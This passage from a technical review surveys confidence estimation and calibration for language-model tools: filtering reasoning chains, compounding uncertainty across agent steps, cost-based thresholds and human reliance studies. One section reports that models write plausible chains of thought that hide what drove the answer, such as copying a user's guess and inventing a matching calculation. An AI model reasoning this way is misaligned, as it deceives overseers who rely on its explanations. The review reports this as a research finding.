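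DeepConf averages this score over a sliding window of, for example, 2,048 tokens. A chain's score can be its lowest window average, the mean of the lowest 10% of its window averages, or the average over its last 2,048 tokens. DeepConf then discards the lowest-scoring chains and weights each remaining chain's vote by its score.

Majority voting over 512 chains per problem from GPT-OSS-120B was 97.0% accurate on AIME 2025. Keeping only the 10% of chains with the most confident endings raised this to 99.9%, a gain of less than one problem out of 30. On another competition, HMMT 2025, the same filter raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-8B from 69.6% to 83.9% but lowered that of GPT-OSS-120B from 92.9% to 88.9%. Fu and colleagues attribute such losses to high confidence in wrong answers. Keeping 90% of the chains is safer but usually changes little. The filter uses no labels, but a builder needs some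 to tell which setting is better.

DeepConf can also stop low-confidence chains early. It completes 16 chains to set a threshold, then stops any later chain whose window average falls below it. On AIME 2025, this method reached 97.9% accuracy with GPT-OSS-120B and used 84.7% fewer tokens than majority voting with 512 chains.

Later results are less favourable to DeepConf. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) sampled 16 chains for each of 500 problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. When comparing chains for the same problem, DeepConf's score, the lowest window average, had an AUROC of 0.585 on MATH problems and 0.625 on school mathematics. Preferring shorter chains gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the AUROC of DeepConf's score fell to about chance, at 0.486 and 0.520. A longer chain has more windows, so its lowest average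 tends to be lower even if its reasoning is no worse.

This was a small study of one model, and the explanation doesn't apply to scores based only on the end of a chain. Those scores don't work for every model either. In tests by Iwase and colleagues, the scores' AUROC ranged from 0.35 to 0.76, and for Ministral3-14B it was below 0.43 on all four problem sets. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that with 128 chains per question, DeepConf's scores barely changed the result of a majority vote unless the filter kept only 10% of the chains, or about 13 votes.

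### Whether longer reasoning improves stated confidence

Longer reasoning can raise accuracy and still make calibration worse. If it raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.75 and average stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.92, overconfidence grows from 10 to 17 percentage points. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern for small models on problems designed to trap them, but doesn't claim it holds generally. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier study in which larger reasoning budgets reduced accuracy sharply while confidence stayed high.

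*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 at its extra-high reasoning setting was worse calibrated than simpler models on prediction-market questions. The paper suggests that long reasoning chains may reinforce the model's initial guess, but comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning length.

*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several valid solutions. Models that wrote long chains were less overconfident than those that wrote short ones, and they lowered their confidence as the tasks became harder. *The Cost of Reasoning* also found lower confidence after longer chains, although for this result it measured confidence by token probabilities.

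These findings can all be true because models tend to write more on harder questions. Long chains can therefore coincide with low confidence, even if making a model write more on a given question would raise its confidence. The type of task probably matters too. A builder who changes the reasoning budget should therefore treat the old recalibration function as out of date.

### Reasoning that doesn't reflect the computation

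A person or a second model can also judge confidence from the written chain of thought, but it may not show how the model reached its answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reviews studies that found models write plausible explanations omitting what drove the answer, including with ordinary prompts.

Suppose 100 reasoning chains contain equally convincing calculations. In 50 of them, the model got its answer from the calculation, and 95% of those answers are right. In the other 50, the model copied the user's guess and wrote a calculation to fit, and 60% of those answers are right. If the two kinds of text look the same, the best confidence estimate based on the text is 0.775 for every answer. This estimate is calibrated, but it can't separate the two groups. If the share of copied guesses rises to 80%, accuracy falls to 67%, but the change can't be detected from the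 text.

Hidden states sometimes show a mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its computation. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question on which a probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote reasoning that seemed to work out the answer. On a harder question, the probe's prediction changed along with the written reasoning. Such a probe predicts which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is right. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* warns that a probe may be able to predict an answer before the model has settled on it.

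Detecting unfaithful reasoning wouldn't be enough to find wrong answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to have higher entropy, but faithfulness had no consistent relationship with correctness across models and datasets. Asking the question again on its own can expose a guess the model copied from the prompt, even if the guess never appears in its reasoning. The same check can expose other errors caused by the prompt.

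## Combining confidence over several steps

Many decision-support tools take several steps to answer a question. For example, an agent (a language model that chooses actions such as searches and reads the results) might look for a contract, then the clause, then the signing date before answering whether a customer can still cancel. Other tools pass work from one model to another. The builder may have a confidence for each step, but the user needs the probability that the final answer is right.

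### Ten steps at 95%

If each of ten steps is right with probability 0.95 and their errors are independent, all ten are right with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60. In the 1,000-question example, however, answers given 0.95 confidence were right only 88% of the time. If the tool is that overconfident at each step, the true probability is 0.88¹⁰ = 0.28, so a 7-point calibration error per step becomes a 32-point error over ten steps.

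Errors in different steps are seldom independent. An agent that misreads the question at the start may get every later step wrong too. Suppose each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, so each fails in five of 100 runs. If no two steps fail in the same run, 50 runs contain an error, and the probability that all ten steps are right is 0.50. If all the steps fail in the same five runs, it is 0.95. A builder who knows only the steps' error rates can conclude only that the probability of every step being right lies between 1 minus the sum of those rates (or 0, if that is negative) and 1 minus the largest of them.

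Multiplying the steps' confidences gives the exact probability that every step is right, even when the steps depend on each other, if each confidence is the probability that a step is right given that all earlier steps were right. But a confidence calibrated on ordinary runs usually differs from this conditional probability because it averages over runs where the earlier steps were right and runs where some were wrong.

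A later step can also correct an earlier error, for example when an agent runs its code and gets an error message. Let c be the probability that the agent's work so far is right. If right work stays right with probability 0.95 and the next step corrects wrong work with probability 0.2, the new probability is

0.95c + 0.2(1 − c).

Starting from c = 1, c drops to 0.95 after one step, 0.91 after two and 0.81 after ten. It never falls below 0.80, however many steps follow.

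| Probability of being right after ten steps | Step accuracy 0.95 | Step accuracy 0.88 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no recovery | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Any dependence, no recovery | 0.50 to 0.95 | 0 to 0.88 |
| Recovery with probability 0.2 per step | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The product suits steps that fail for unrelated reasons and are not checked later, such as copying ten figures from ten documents into a total. The bounds are appropriate when the builder knows each step's accuracy but not how the errors overlap. The recovery model fits tasks with feedback, but its recovery rate is hard to measure because doing so requires labels on intermediate results. A rate of 0.2 may also be optimistic. In the hard mathematics problems that Subhnil and colleagues studied, some wrong chains contained a step after which at most about one continuation in ten succeeded.

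A final answer can also be right even if a step was wrong. The agent may never use the wrong result, two errors may cancel out, or the agent may guess correctly. Lucky guesses matter most for yes-or-no questions. If all the steps are right in 60% of runs and half of the other runs reach the right answer by chance, 80% of the answers are right. The product of the step accuracies is then too low a confidence for the answer, but it is still the right confidence for the explanation. A builder who shows users the agent's reasoning should therefore have an expert grade the steps as well as the answers.

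### Uncertainty that a step inherits

The methods below mostly work with uncertainty scores instead of probabilities of being right. The starting point for some of them is the chain rule for entropy. If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the results of the steps, the entropy of a whole run is

H(Y₁, …, Y_T) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂ | Y₁) + … + H(Y_T | Y₁, …, Y_{T−1}),

where H(Y₂ | Y₁) is the average uncertainty about the second result once the first is known. A single step's result can vary for two reasons, and its total entropy splits accordingly:

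H(Y_t) = H(Y_t | Y₁, …, Y_{t−1}) + I(Y_t; Y₁, …, Y_{t−1}).

The first term is the uncertainty that remains when the earlier results are fixed. The second, called mutual information, is the uncertainty added to the step because the earlier results could have been different.

In the treaty example, suppose the question doesn't make clear which treaty the user means. The agent's first step chooses the Peace of Westphalia in 70% of runs and the Treaty of the Pyrenees in 30%. The second step always finds the correct year for the chosen treaty, 1648 or 1659. Once the treaty is fixed, the year has zero entropy. Over all runs, the year's entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204 = 0.61 nats, all of which comes from the first step. A builder who resamples only the second step will therefore see perfect agreement and miss this uncertainty.

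The entropy of the whole run is also 0.61, because the choice of treaty determines everything else. Adding the total entropies of the two steps would give 1.22 and count the same uncertainty twice.

### Weighting each step by its context

*SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines the uncertainties of all an agent's steps and gives more weight to steps where the agent seems to have gone off course. In each step, the agent writes a thought, takes an action and receives an observation, such as a search result. The uncertainty U of a step comes from the average log-probability of the tokens in the thought and action.

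The weight W comes from two distances. One is between the original question and the agent's work so far, and the other is between the agent's latest thought and action and the observation that came back. A small language model trained on reading comprehension supplies both. In the simple version of the method, W is their sum. In the trained version, a hidden Markov model uses the distances to infer whether the agent is on course, moderately off course or far off course at each step. Training this model requires steps that people have marked with these three states. The score for a run of N steps is

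√[(1/N) Σ (WᵢUᵢ)²].

For example, take three steps with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1. The last step alone gives 0.1 and the plain average gives 0.27. The formula gives 0.36 with equal weights and 0.70 if the middle step has a weight of 2. Because the formula averages over steps, ten steps at 0.1 get the same score as two. The score therefore can't be the probability of an error somewhere in the run, which would grow with the number of steps.

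The researchers tested agents built on Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and GPT-4o. They used HotpotQA (questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia article), MMLU (exam questions), and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions with unstated intermediate steps). The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Score | HotpotQA | MMLU | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability as a single-step score | 0.690 | 0.580 | 0.607 |
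| All steps, equal weights | 0.742 | 0.617 | 0.645 |
| SAUP, simple distances | 0.754 | 0.634 | 0.790 |
| SAUP, trained on marked steps | 0.768 | 0.644 | 0.793 |

Including the earlier steps helped on all three datasets, but weighting the steps made a large difference only on StrategyQA. Training on labeled steps improved the simple version by at most 0.014 in AUROC, the study's only metric, so a builder without labels loses little by skipping it. With GPT-4o on HotpotQA, the trained version did slightly worse than equal weights (0.778 against 0.782).

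### Separating inherited uncertainty by sampling

*UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps directly. At each step, the program samples ten possible decisions from the model, picks one at random and carries it out, until the agent gives a final answer. It does this ten times, so a five-step task takes 500 sampled decisions. To score a particular answer, the program uses runs that end with it. The method needs token probabilities but no labels.

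The uncertainty intrinsic to a step is the entropy of its ten sampled decisions. Mutual information is much harder to measure, because it depends on what the agent would have done after every possible earlier decision. Duan and colleagues assume that similar decisions lead to similar continuations. The amount inherited from an earlier step then becomes

−ln Σ K(dₙ),

where dₙ is the distance between the decision that the run followed and the nth alternative sampled at that step, and K is a bell-shaped function with its peak at zero distance. If the alternatives were all nearly the same, the next step inherits little.

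The current step's own probabilities cancel out of this formula, so the estimate depends only on how varied the earlier decisions were. If an agent could start with any of ten very different searches that all lead to the same page and the same answer, the estimate would be high even though the choice of search adds no uncertainty to the answer. The proof that the method converges also assumes that the entropy of the whole run equals the sum of the steps' total entropies, which is true only for independent steps, as the treaty example shows.

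The last operation corrects for the length of the run by dividing the total by the sum over steps of 1 + (inherited/intrinsic). If both steps of a run have an intrinsic uncertainty of 0.5 and the second also inherits 1.5, the total is 2.5, the divisor is 1 + 4 = 5 and the score is 0.5, the same as it would be without any inherited uncertainty. The final score is therefore a weighted average of the intrinsic uncertainties, with more weight on steps that inherit more. This makes UProp more like SAUP than the theory behind it suggests.

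Duan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. On tasks that an agent solves by typing Linux commands, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best alternative, which averages the entropy of each step over the same runs. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing the inherited part from UProp lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 4 to 7 points, to an average of 0.718. Plain averaging did better than that, so most of the drop probably doesn't reflect the value of inherited uncertainty. The gain of about 2 points over plain averaging is the fairer estimate of that value.

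They also report that inherited uncertainty dominates the later steps of a run. The method adds a contribution from every earlier step, so the inherited share would tend to grow with the number of steps anyway. As with SAUP, they tested how well the scores work for ranking answers and choosing which to reject, but not whether the scores are calibrated.

### Following errors from one agent to another

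When several agents work on a task, one output may draw on several earlier ones. *PropUQ-MAS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) represents each output as a point in a graph, with an arrow from every earlier output that it used. If agents reply to each other repeatedly, each reply becomes a new point, so the arrows always run from earlier outputs to later ones.

The method needs two kinds of number. The local uncertainty u is the probability that an agent makes a mistake of its own. It can come from the agent's stated confidence or from token probabilities. The acceptance weight α is the probability that an agent accepts an earlier output if that output is wrong. Nobody knows during a run which outputs are wrong, so the program asks each agent how far it relied on each message and uses the reply as α. The probability r that an output is wrong is then

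r = 1 − (1 − u) × Π(1 − αr′),

where r′ is the same probability for an earlier output, and the product runs over all the earlier outputs that the agent used.

In one of the paper's examples, three agents calculated how many hours each of four painters had worked, and a fourth agent summarised their answers. Two of the three wrongly divided by four, but the summariser followed them and rejected the third agent's correct answer.

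| Agent | Probability of error (r′) | Summariser's acceptance (α) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics agent, wrong | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Science agent, wrong | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Code agent, right | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The summariser's local uncertainty was only 0.10, even though its answer was wrong. The formula gives an uncertainty of 1 − 0.90 × 0.82 × 0.73 × 0.985 = 0.47, which is a much better warning of the error.

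The formula includes two of the simple models above as special cases. If every agent in a chain of ten accepts everything and u = 0.05, the formula reduces to the product, and the last output is right with probability 0.60. If each agent instead accepts a wrong input with probability 0.8, it corrects a wrong input with probability 0.19, and the last output is right with probability about 0.81. This second figure is optimistic because it assumes that an agent that questions a wrong message always avoids the error.

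The formula also assumes that errors reach an agent independently. The mathematics and science agents made the same mistake, so their errors were probably related. If the science agent's error reached the summariser whenever the mathematics agent's did, the estimate would fall from 0.47 to 0.35. The local uncertainty should exclude doubt about the inputs. If an agent's stated confidence already includes that doubt, the formula counts it twice.

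Liu and colleagues tested four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on school mathematics, medical exam questions (MedQA) and programming tasks. The agents worked in a chain, reported to a summariser or exchanged messages as equals. The formula improved the ranking of final answers in most settings, with a median relative gain in AUROC of 7%. The gains were largest where the final agent's own confidence poorly predicted whether the answer was correct. For a chain of Qwen3-8B agents on MedQA, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.600 to 0.791, and that of token probability from 0.754 to 0.842. In a few settings the formula made the ranking worse. For a chain of Qwen3-14B agents on school mathematics, the AUROC of token probability fell from 0.715 to 0.677.

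The formula can also help detect errors before the run ends. In a chain of agents on MedQA, GPT-5.5 labeled which intermediate outputs had errors serious enough to mislead later agents. For the third agent, which refines the plan, the AUROC for detecting these errors rose from 0.671 with stated confidence alone to 0.789 with the formula.

The agents' reports of how much they had accepted from earlier output predicted whether they repeated its errors. When the earlier output was wrong, the later agent repeated the error 5% of the time if it reported very low reliance and 97% of the time if it reported very high reliance. But setting every acceptance weight to 1 lowered the AUROC for Qwen3-8B by only 0.003 to 0.044, so a builder could skip asking agents how much they accepted at first.

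The method needs no labels, and its output has the form of a probability. But the researchers measured only ranking, using AUROC and a measure of how useful the scores are for deciding which answers to reject. If agents in a chain have a local uncertainty of 0.05 but a true error rate of 0.12, the formula will compound that underestimate just as multiplication does. Recalibrating the local uncertainties first would usually require labels.

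### Passing on the alternatives

A confidence score can show the next agent that an answer is uncertain, but not which other answers to consider. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a probability and 64 numbers compressed from the model's hidden states. These numbers are meant to preserve how the first agent's evidence bears on that candidate. The receiving agent also sees the question and new evidence, but not the first agent's evidence.

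When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the probabilities. In one form of the update, the new weight of a candidate is proportional to

[(1 − a) × inherited probability + a × probability from the new evidence] × e^ρ.

The network outputs a, which sets the weight given to the new evidence, and ρ, an adjustment for each candidate based on its 64 numbers. Suppose two candidates have inherited probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the new evidence alone gives 0.2 and 0.8, and a is 0.5. The mixture is then 0.55 and 0.45. If ρ is 0 for the first candidate and 0.5 for the second, the probabilities become 0.43 and 0.57, and the answer changes to the second candidate.

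In a statistics question that the researchers picked afterwards as an illustration, the first agent gave the wrong option, D, a probability of 0.92 and the right one, B, 0.05. B rose to 0.77 after a new derivation and to 0.87 after a check of that derivation. LProp can recover only answers on the original list. For open questions, it reserves some probability for "other" but can't identify that answer.

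LProp requires access to hidden states and a labelled training set. Shi and colleagues used 4,096 training questions for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 512 each for StrategyQA, MMLU mathematics and HotpotQA, plus smaller sets for choosing settings. They tested Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B on all four datasets, splitting the evidence for each question between the two agents. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations, ranging from 0.616 to 0.850.

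In the comparison, SAUP and UProp did much worse on StrategyQA than in their own papers. SAUP's AUROC was 0.507 with both models, and UProp's was 0.462 with Qwen3-8B and 0.519 with Mistral-7B, all close to chance. The set-up was different, though, and SAUP ran with its simple distances. LProp's lead also partly reflects supervised training on labels, mostly from the same dataset. Even so, the low scores suggest that a builder shouldn't expect the original results for SAUP or UProp to hold on a new kind of agent.

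The researchers report accuracy and ranking for LProp but no calibration measure. They did measure the Brier score of a separate estimator, which uses the hidden states at each step of a run to predict whether the final answer is wrong. They trained it on 512 labelled questions and recalibrated it on another 103 to 123. On HotpotQA, its Brier score was 0.153 with Qwen3-8B and 0.117 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.168 and 0.158 for recalibrated semantic entropy. On StrategyQA, the best other method scored about the same (0.194 against 0.195). None of the four studies reports an ECE, so a builder who wants a probability from any of these methods has to recalibrate the score and check it on final answers.

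### Scoring steps or sampling whole runs

A builder can score the steps of a single run, or run the whole task several times and measure how often the final answers agree. Repeating the task needs no rule for combining step scores. Each run makes the early decisions again, so uncertainty in those decisions carries through to the final answers.

Two of the studies allow a comparison, and they support different conclusions. In Shi and colleagues' tests of the separate estimator, semantic entropy from ten complete runs had AUROCs of 0.753 and 0.830 on HotpotQA and 0.692 on StrategyQA. Token entropy from a single run had AUROCs only 0.03 to 0.04 lower, at 0.713, 0.798 and 0.660.

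On MedQA with a chain of Qwen3-8B agents, Liu and colleagues found that scoring steps was both better and faster.

| Method | AUROC | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| MATU, which compares several complete runs | 0.718 | 41.4 |
| UProp | 0.650 | 11.3 |
| Token probability of the final output | 0.754 | 1.1 |
| PropUQ-MAS with token probability | 0.842 | 1.3 |

The comparison used only one dataset and one model, and didn't include simple agreement between final answers. Sampling is still worth trying when a task has few steps and the early decisions are ambiguous.

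An agent that sends emails or changes a database can't safely repeat a run ten times unless its builder provides a copy of the environment where actions have no real effects. Scoring each step also lets the tool act on a low score before the run ends. Neither scoring steps nor repeating runs reliably catches a falsehood that the model produces every time.

A builder without labels can combine step-based scores with repeated runs by using the repeated runs only for fitting. BASC, which fits confidence to agreement between pairs of answers, could treat two complete runs as a pair and use the first run's step-based score. After fitting, each new task would need only one run. None of these studies tried this, and the gap between agreement and correctness would remain.

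### When a step passes on only its result

Suppose the first step in the treaty example passes on "Peace of Westphalia" without its 70% probability. A later document then describes the parties as France and Spain, which is four times as likely if the user means the Treaty of the Pyrenees. An agent with the original probabilities can compare 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 with 0.7 and raise the Treaty of the Pyrenees to 63%. An agent with only the result has no alternative to compare. Passing on the number 0.7 as well would show that the choice was doubtful, but not what else to look up.

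The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes this as a central problem when agents work together. One agent treats another's uncertain claim as fact instead of asking for clarification, and the error spreads. The survey also notes that most tool-use methods address whether to call a tool but not how to handle errors in its output, so a search result can enter the chain as though it were certain.

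Shi and colleagues measured how much the information one agent passes to the next affects accuracy. They trained versions of LProp that received the same new evidence but different information from the first agent. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

| Dataset | First agent's answer | Probabilities only | Short text summary | Full LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 70.9% | 78.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |
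| StrategyQA | 65.2% | 66.7% | 73.3% | 75.2% |
| MMLU mathematics | 89.5% | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| HotpotQA | 47.9% | 47.3% | 49.6% | 51.4% |

The table shows that probabilities alone were often a poor substitute for the evidence behind them. The text summary of the first agent's evidence, at most 128 tokens long, gave most of the improvement on three of the four datasets and half of it on HotpotQA. No version received the answer alone, so the table doesn't show the full loss in performance from leaving out uncertainty.

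This is useful for builders who can't read hidden states. They can have each step pass on a summary of its main alternatives, with a rough probability for each and a sentence or two of evidence. The receiving network in the experiment was trained on labels, so a model that is only prompted may use the same summary less effectively. Shi and colleagues warn that confidence and explanations kept in an agent's memory can become out of date or contradict later evidence, so the summaries also need revising during the run.

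## Deciding when to accept, check or defer an answer

After a tool estimates the probability that its final answer is right, someone must decide whether to use the answer or check it first. The best cut-off depends on how much harm an error would do and how much effort a check takes, so no single confidence level suits every purpose.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose using a wrong answer costs 10, using a right one costs nothing, and a check costs 1 and always finds the right answer. Accepting an answer that is right with probability p costs 10(1 − p) on average. This is less than the cost of a check when

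10(1 − p) < 1, or p > 0.90.

With other costs, the threshold is 1 − (cost of a check / cost of an error). The table uses the costs above for the 1,000-question example.

| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Answers | Cost of accepting, if the stated confidence were right | Actual average cost of accepting | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 500 | 250 | 600 | 500 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 300 | 600 | 900 | 300 |
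| 0.50 | 0.45 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 200 |

The tool accepts the top group because its confidence of 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.90. But 60 of the group's 500 answers are wrong, so accepting them all costs 600, which is 100 more than checking them all.

The other two groups are also overconfident, but their stated and true values are all below 0.90, so correcting them wouldn't change any decisions. Recalibrating only these two groups would cut the ECE from 0.075 to 0.035 and save no money. If an error cost 4, the threshold would be 0.75, and the middle group would matter instead. Accepting the top group would then be correct (240 against 500), but the tool would wrongly accept the middle group (360 against 300).

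If the builder fixes the number of checks in advance, only the order of the answers matters, so calibration isn't needed and a score without a probability scale, such as semantic entropy, will do. A lawyer with time for 200 checks should take the 200 least confident answers, which contain 110 of the 260 errors. A random 200 would contain about 52. BASC's gains when the system abstained on its least confident answers also came from ranking. Probabilities matter when deciding how many checks to pay for. One more check in the top group prevents 0.12 errors on average, which is worth 1.2, so it would pay to buy more of the lawyer's time.

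Real checks miss some errors. If a quick check catches only 80% of them, the expected loss from checking is 1 + 2(1 − p), and the threshold for accepting falls to 0.875. Deferring to a specialist who catches every error has a loss of 2. The expected loss is then lowest when answers are accepted above 0.875, checked between 0.50 and 0.875, and deferred below 0.50. At their true accuracies, the three groups in the example fall into the accept, check and defer ranges, in that order.

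### Expected tool-calling utility

ECE ignores the consequences of decisions, so some researchers measure the value of those decisions instead. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) does this for tool calls, the commands a model uses to operate other software. Executing a wrong call can be as harmless as looking up the wrong tennis player or as harmful as deleting someone's files.

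Their measure, expected tool-calling utility, assigns a value to each of four outcomes: executing a right call (tp), executing a wrong call (fp), not executing a wrong call (tn) and not executing a right call (fn). The best policy is to execute a call when its confidence is above

τ = (tn − fp) / [(tp − fn) + (tn − fp)].

They set tp to 1 and both values for not executing to 0, which leaves only the penalty fp to choose. A penalty of −9 gives a threshold of 0.9, −1 gives 0.5, and −1/9 gives 0.1. The utility is the average value per call when the tool follows this rule.

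The high-risk setting, with fp = −9, is the same problem as the one in the table. Compared with checking everything, accepting a right answer gains 1 point and accepting a wrong one loses 9. The example tool therefore scores 440 − 540 = −100, or −0.10 per question, while a tool that accepts nothing scores 0.

MICE, the confidence estimator proposed with this measure, decodes a rough version of the tool call from every layer of the model and measures how similar each version is to the final call. The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually over the later layers may be more reliable than one that changes sharply at the end. A classifier combines these similarities with the model's own probability for the call. Training the classifier took 1,500 calls labelled right or wrong, 30 for each of 50 tools.

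With three small Llama models, the best version of MICE had a calibration error of 0.03 to 0.04, about the same as token probability recalibrated on the same labels. These errors were measured with a variant of ECE that uses smoothing instead of bins. In the high-risk setting, MICE scored 0.013 to 0.024 per call, while recalibrated token probability scored 0.000 because it was hardly ever high enough to justify executing a call. This advantage was small, and for one of the three models it was not statistically significant. Raw token probability scored between -1.53 and -0.32 per call. At a threshold of 0.5, MICE scored 0.07 to 0.10, significantly more than recalibrated token probability for all three models.

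MICE did no better than recalibrated token probability on a tool missing from its training data. A builder who often adds tools would need new labels to keep MICE's advantage.

### Utility relative to a perfect estimator

Some tasks don't fit the assumption that not executing a call is worth 0 whether the call was right or wrong. Rejecting a correct diagnosis, for example, may itself do harm. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption in a measure called expected utility renormalised by the oracle (EURO). The oracle is an imaginary estimator that accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one.

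For a right answer, what matters is how much better it is to accept than to reject it, tp − fn. For a wrong one, it is how much better it is to reject than to accept it, tn − fp. Dividing the second difference by the sum of both gives the threshold τ, so one number still describes the costs. Then

EURO = [(1 − τ) × right answers accepted + τ × wrong answers rejected] / [(1 − τ) × all right answers + τ × all wrong answers].

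The oracle scores 1, and an estimator that gets every decision wrong scores 0. At τ = 0.9, the example tool accepts 440 right answers and rejects 200 wrong ones, for a score of (44 + 180)/(74 + 234) = 0.73. Rejecting everything scores 0.76. Builders should always compute the score for rejecting everything, because a method can score high without separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, when half the answers are right, a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75 averaged over all thresholds.

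The ACUTE estimators are random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees. They predict correctness from the model's activations and token probability, and they need labelled answers from the task. The table gives results averaged over six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The activations come from the last third of the layers. EURO is the average over all thresholds.

| Task | Measure | Raw token probability | Recalibrated token probability | ACUTE |
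|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | Calibration error | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | EURO | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Tool calls (APIGen) | Calibration error | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| | EURO | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Summaries of scientific papers | Calibration error | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| | EURO | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

On tool calls, ACUTE had the higher calibration error but led to much better decisions, because it separated right calls from wrong ones. On summaries, it had almost no advantage. All the methods scored 0.92 at high thresholds, probably because they rejected nearly every summary. The correctness labels were also crude, because a summary counted as right if its word overlap with a reference passed a fixed level.

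With Gemma-3-12B on tool calls, most of the activation-based versions did better with 25 labelled examples than recalibrated token probability did with 1,000. They may also need few labels on other tasks, but this result comes from one model and one dataset.

### What people do with displayed confidence

Many tools leave the decision to a person, who may not treat a confidence of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) first showed participants a model's answer and explanation without a confidence score, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was right. Participants' estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better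 at spotting errors.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they analysed only the cases where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. However, people's own answers didn't become more accurate. People chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions, so low confidence is useful only to someone who has a better source to turn to.

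People can learn to correct for confidence scores that are consistently wrong. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 participants used an AI's displayed confidence to judge whether its answer was right, and got feedback immediately after each judgement. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as the 86% reached with an AI that wasn't overconfident. When high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other conditions.

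Calibration is still necessary. Users of a legal or medical tool may wait months to learn whether an answer was right, if they ever do. Users who have learned to discount an overconfident tool will discount it too much after it is recalibrated, unless someone tells them the numbers have changed.

Where uncertainty is displayed also affects whether people accept or check an answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more. Showing uncertainty for each reasoning step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. No display reliably improved participants' accuracy. The scores came from the model's token probabilities and stated confidence, which tools commonly show, so the study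 doesn't test what well-calibrated scores could achieve.

### Trials with physicians

A medical trial gives more encouraging evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six invented cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

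Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial didn't test the benchmark figure and the case rating separately, so it can't show which one helped. Inserted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than mistakes that language models tend to share. Real recommendations are also unlikely to be wrong half the time.

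Without such cues, physicians often reject correct advice and accept incorrect advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians whose first answer was wrong adopted the model's correct advice 64.3% of the time. Those whose first answer was right kept it against incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. A physician who reviews the model's answer is therefore far from the perfect check assumed in the first table. Builders should measure how many errors their reviewers catch before setting a threshold.

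People also reject good advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right only 49.8% of the time even after seeing its answer, and explanations did not help. The more confident they had been at first, the less likely they were to switch to a conflicting AI answer.

A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found only two studies that tested the effect of displaying an AI's confidence. In one, showing the AI's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the displayed certainty was high. High-confidence errors may therefore do more harm when users can see the confidence, which is another reason to check calibration in the highest-confidence group first.

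### Errors that averages hide

Calibration over all questions doesn't guarantee calibration for any one kind of question. In the earlier example, the recalibrated tool gave 500 answers a confidence of 0.88, which matched their overall accuracy. But accuracy was 0.95 for the 400 answers about definitions and 0.60 for the 100 about deadlines.

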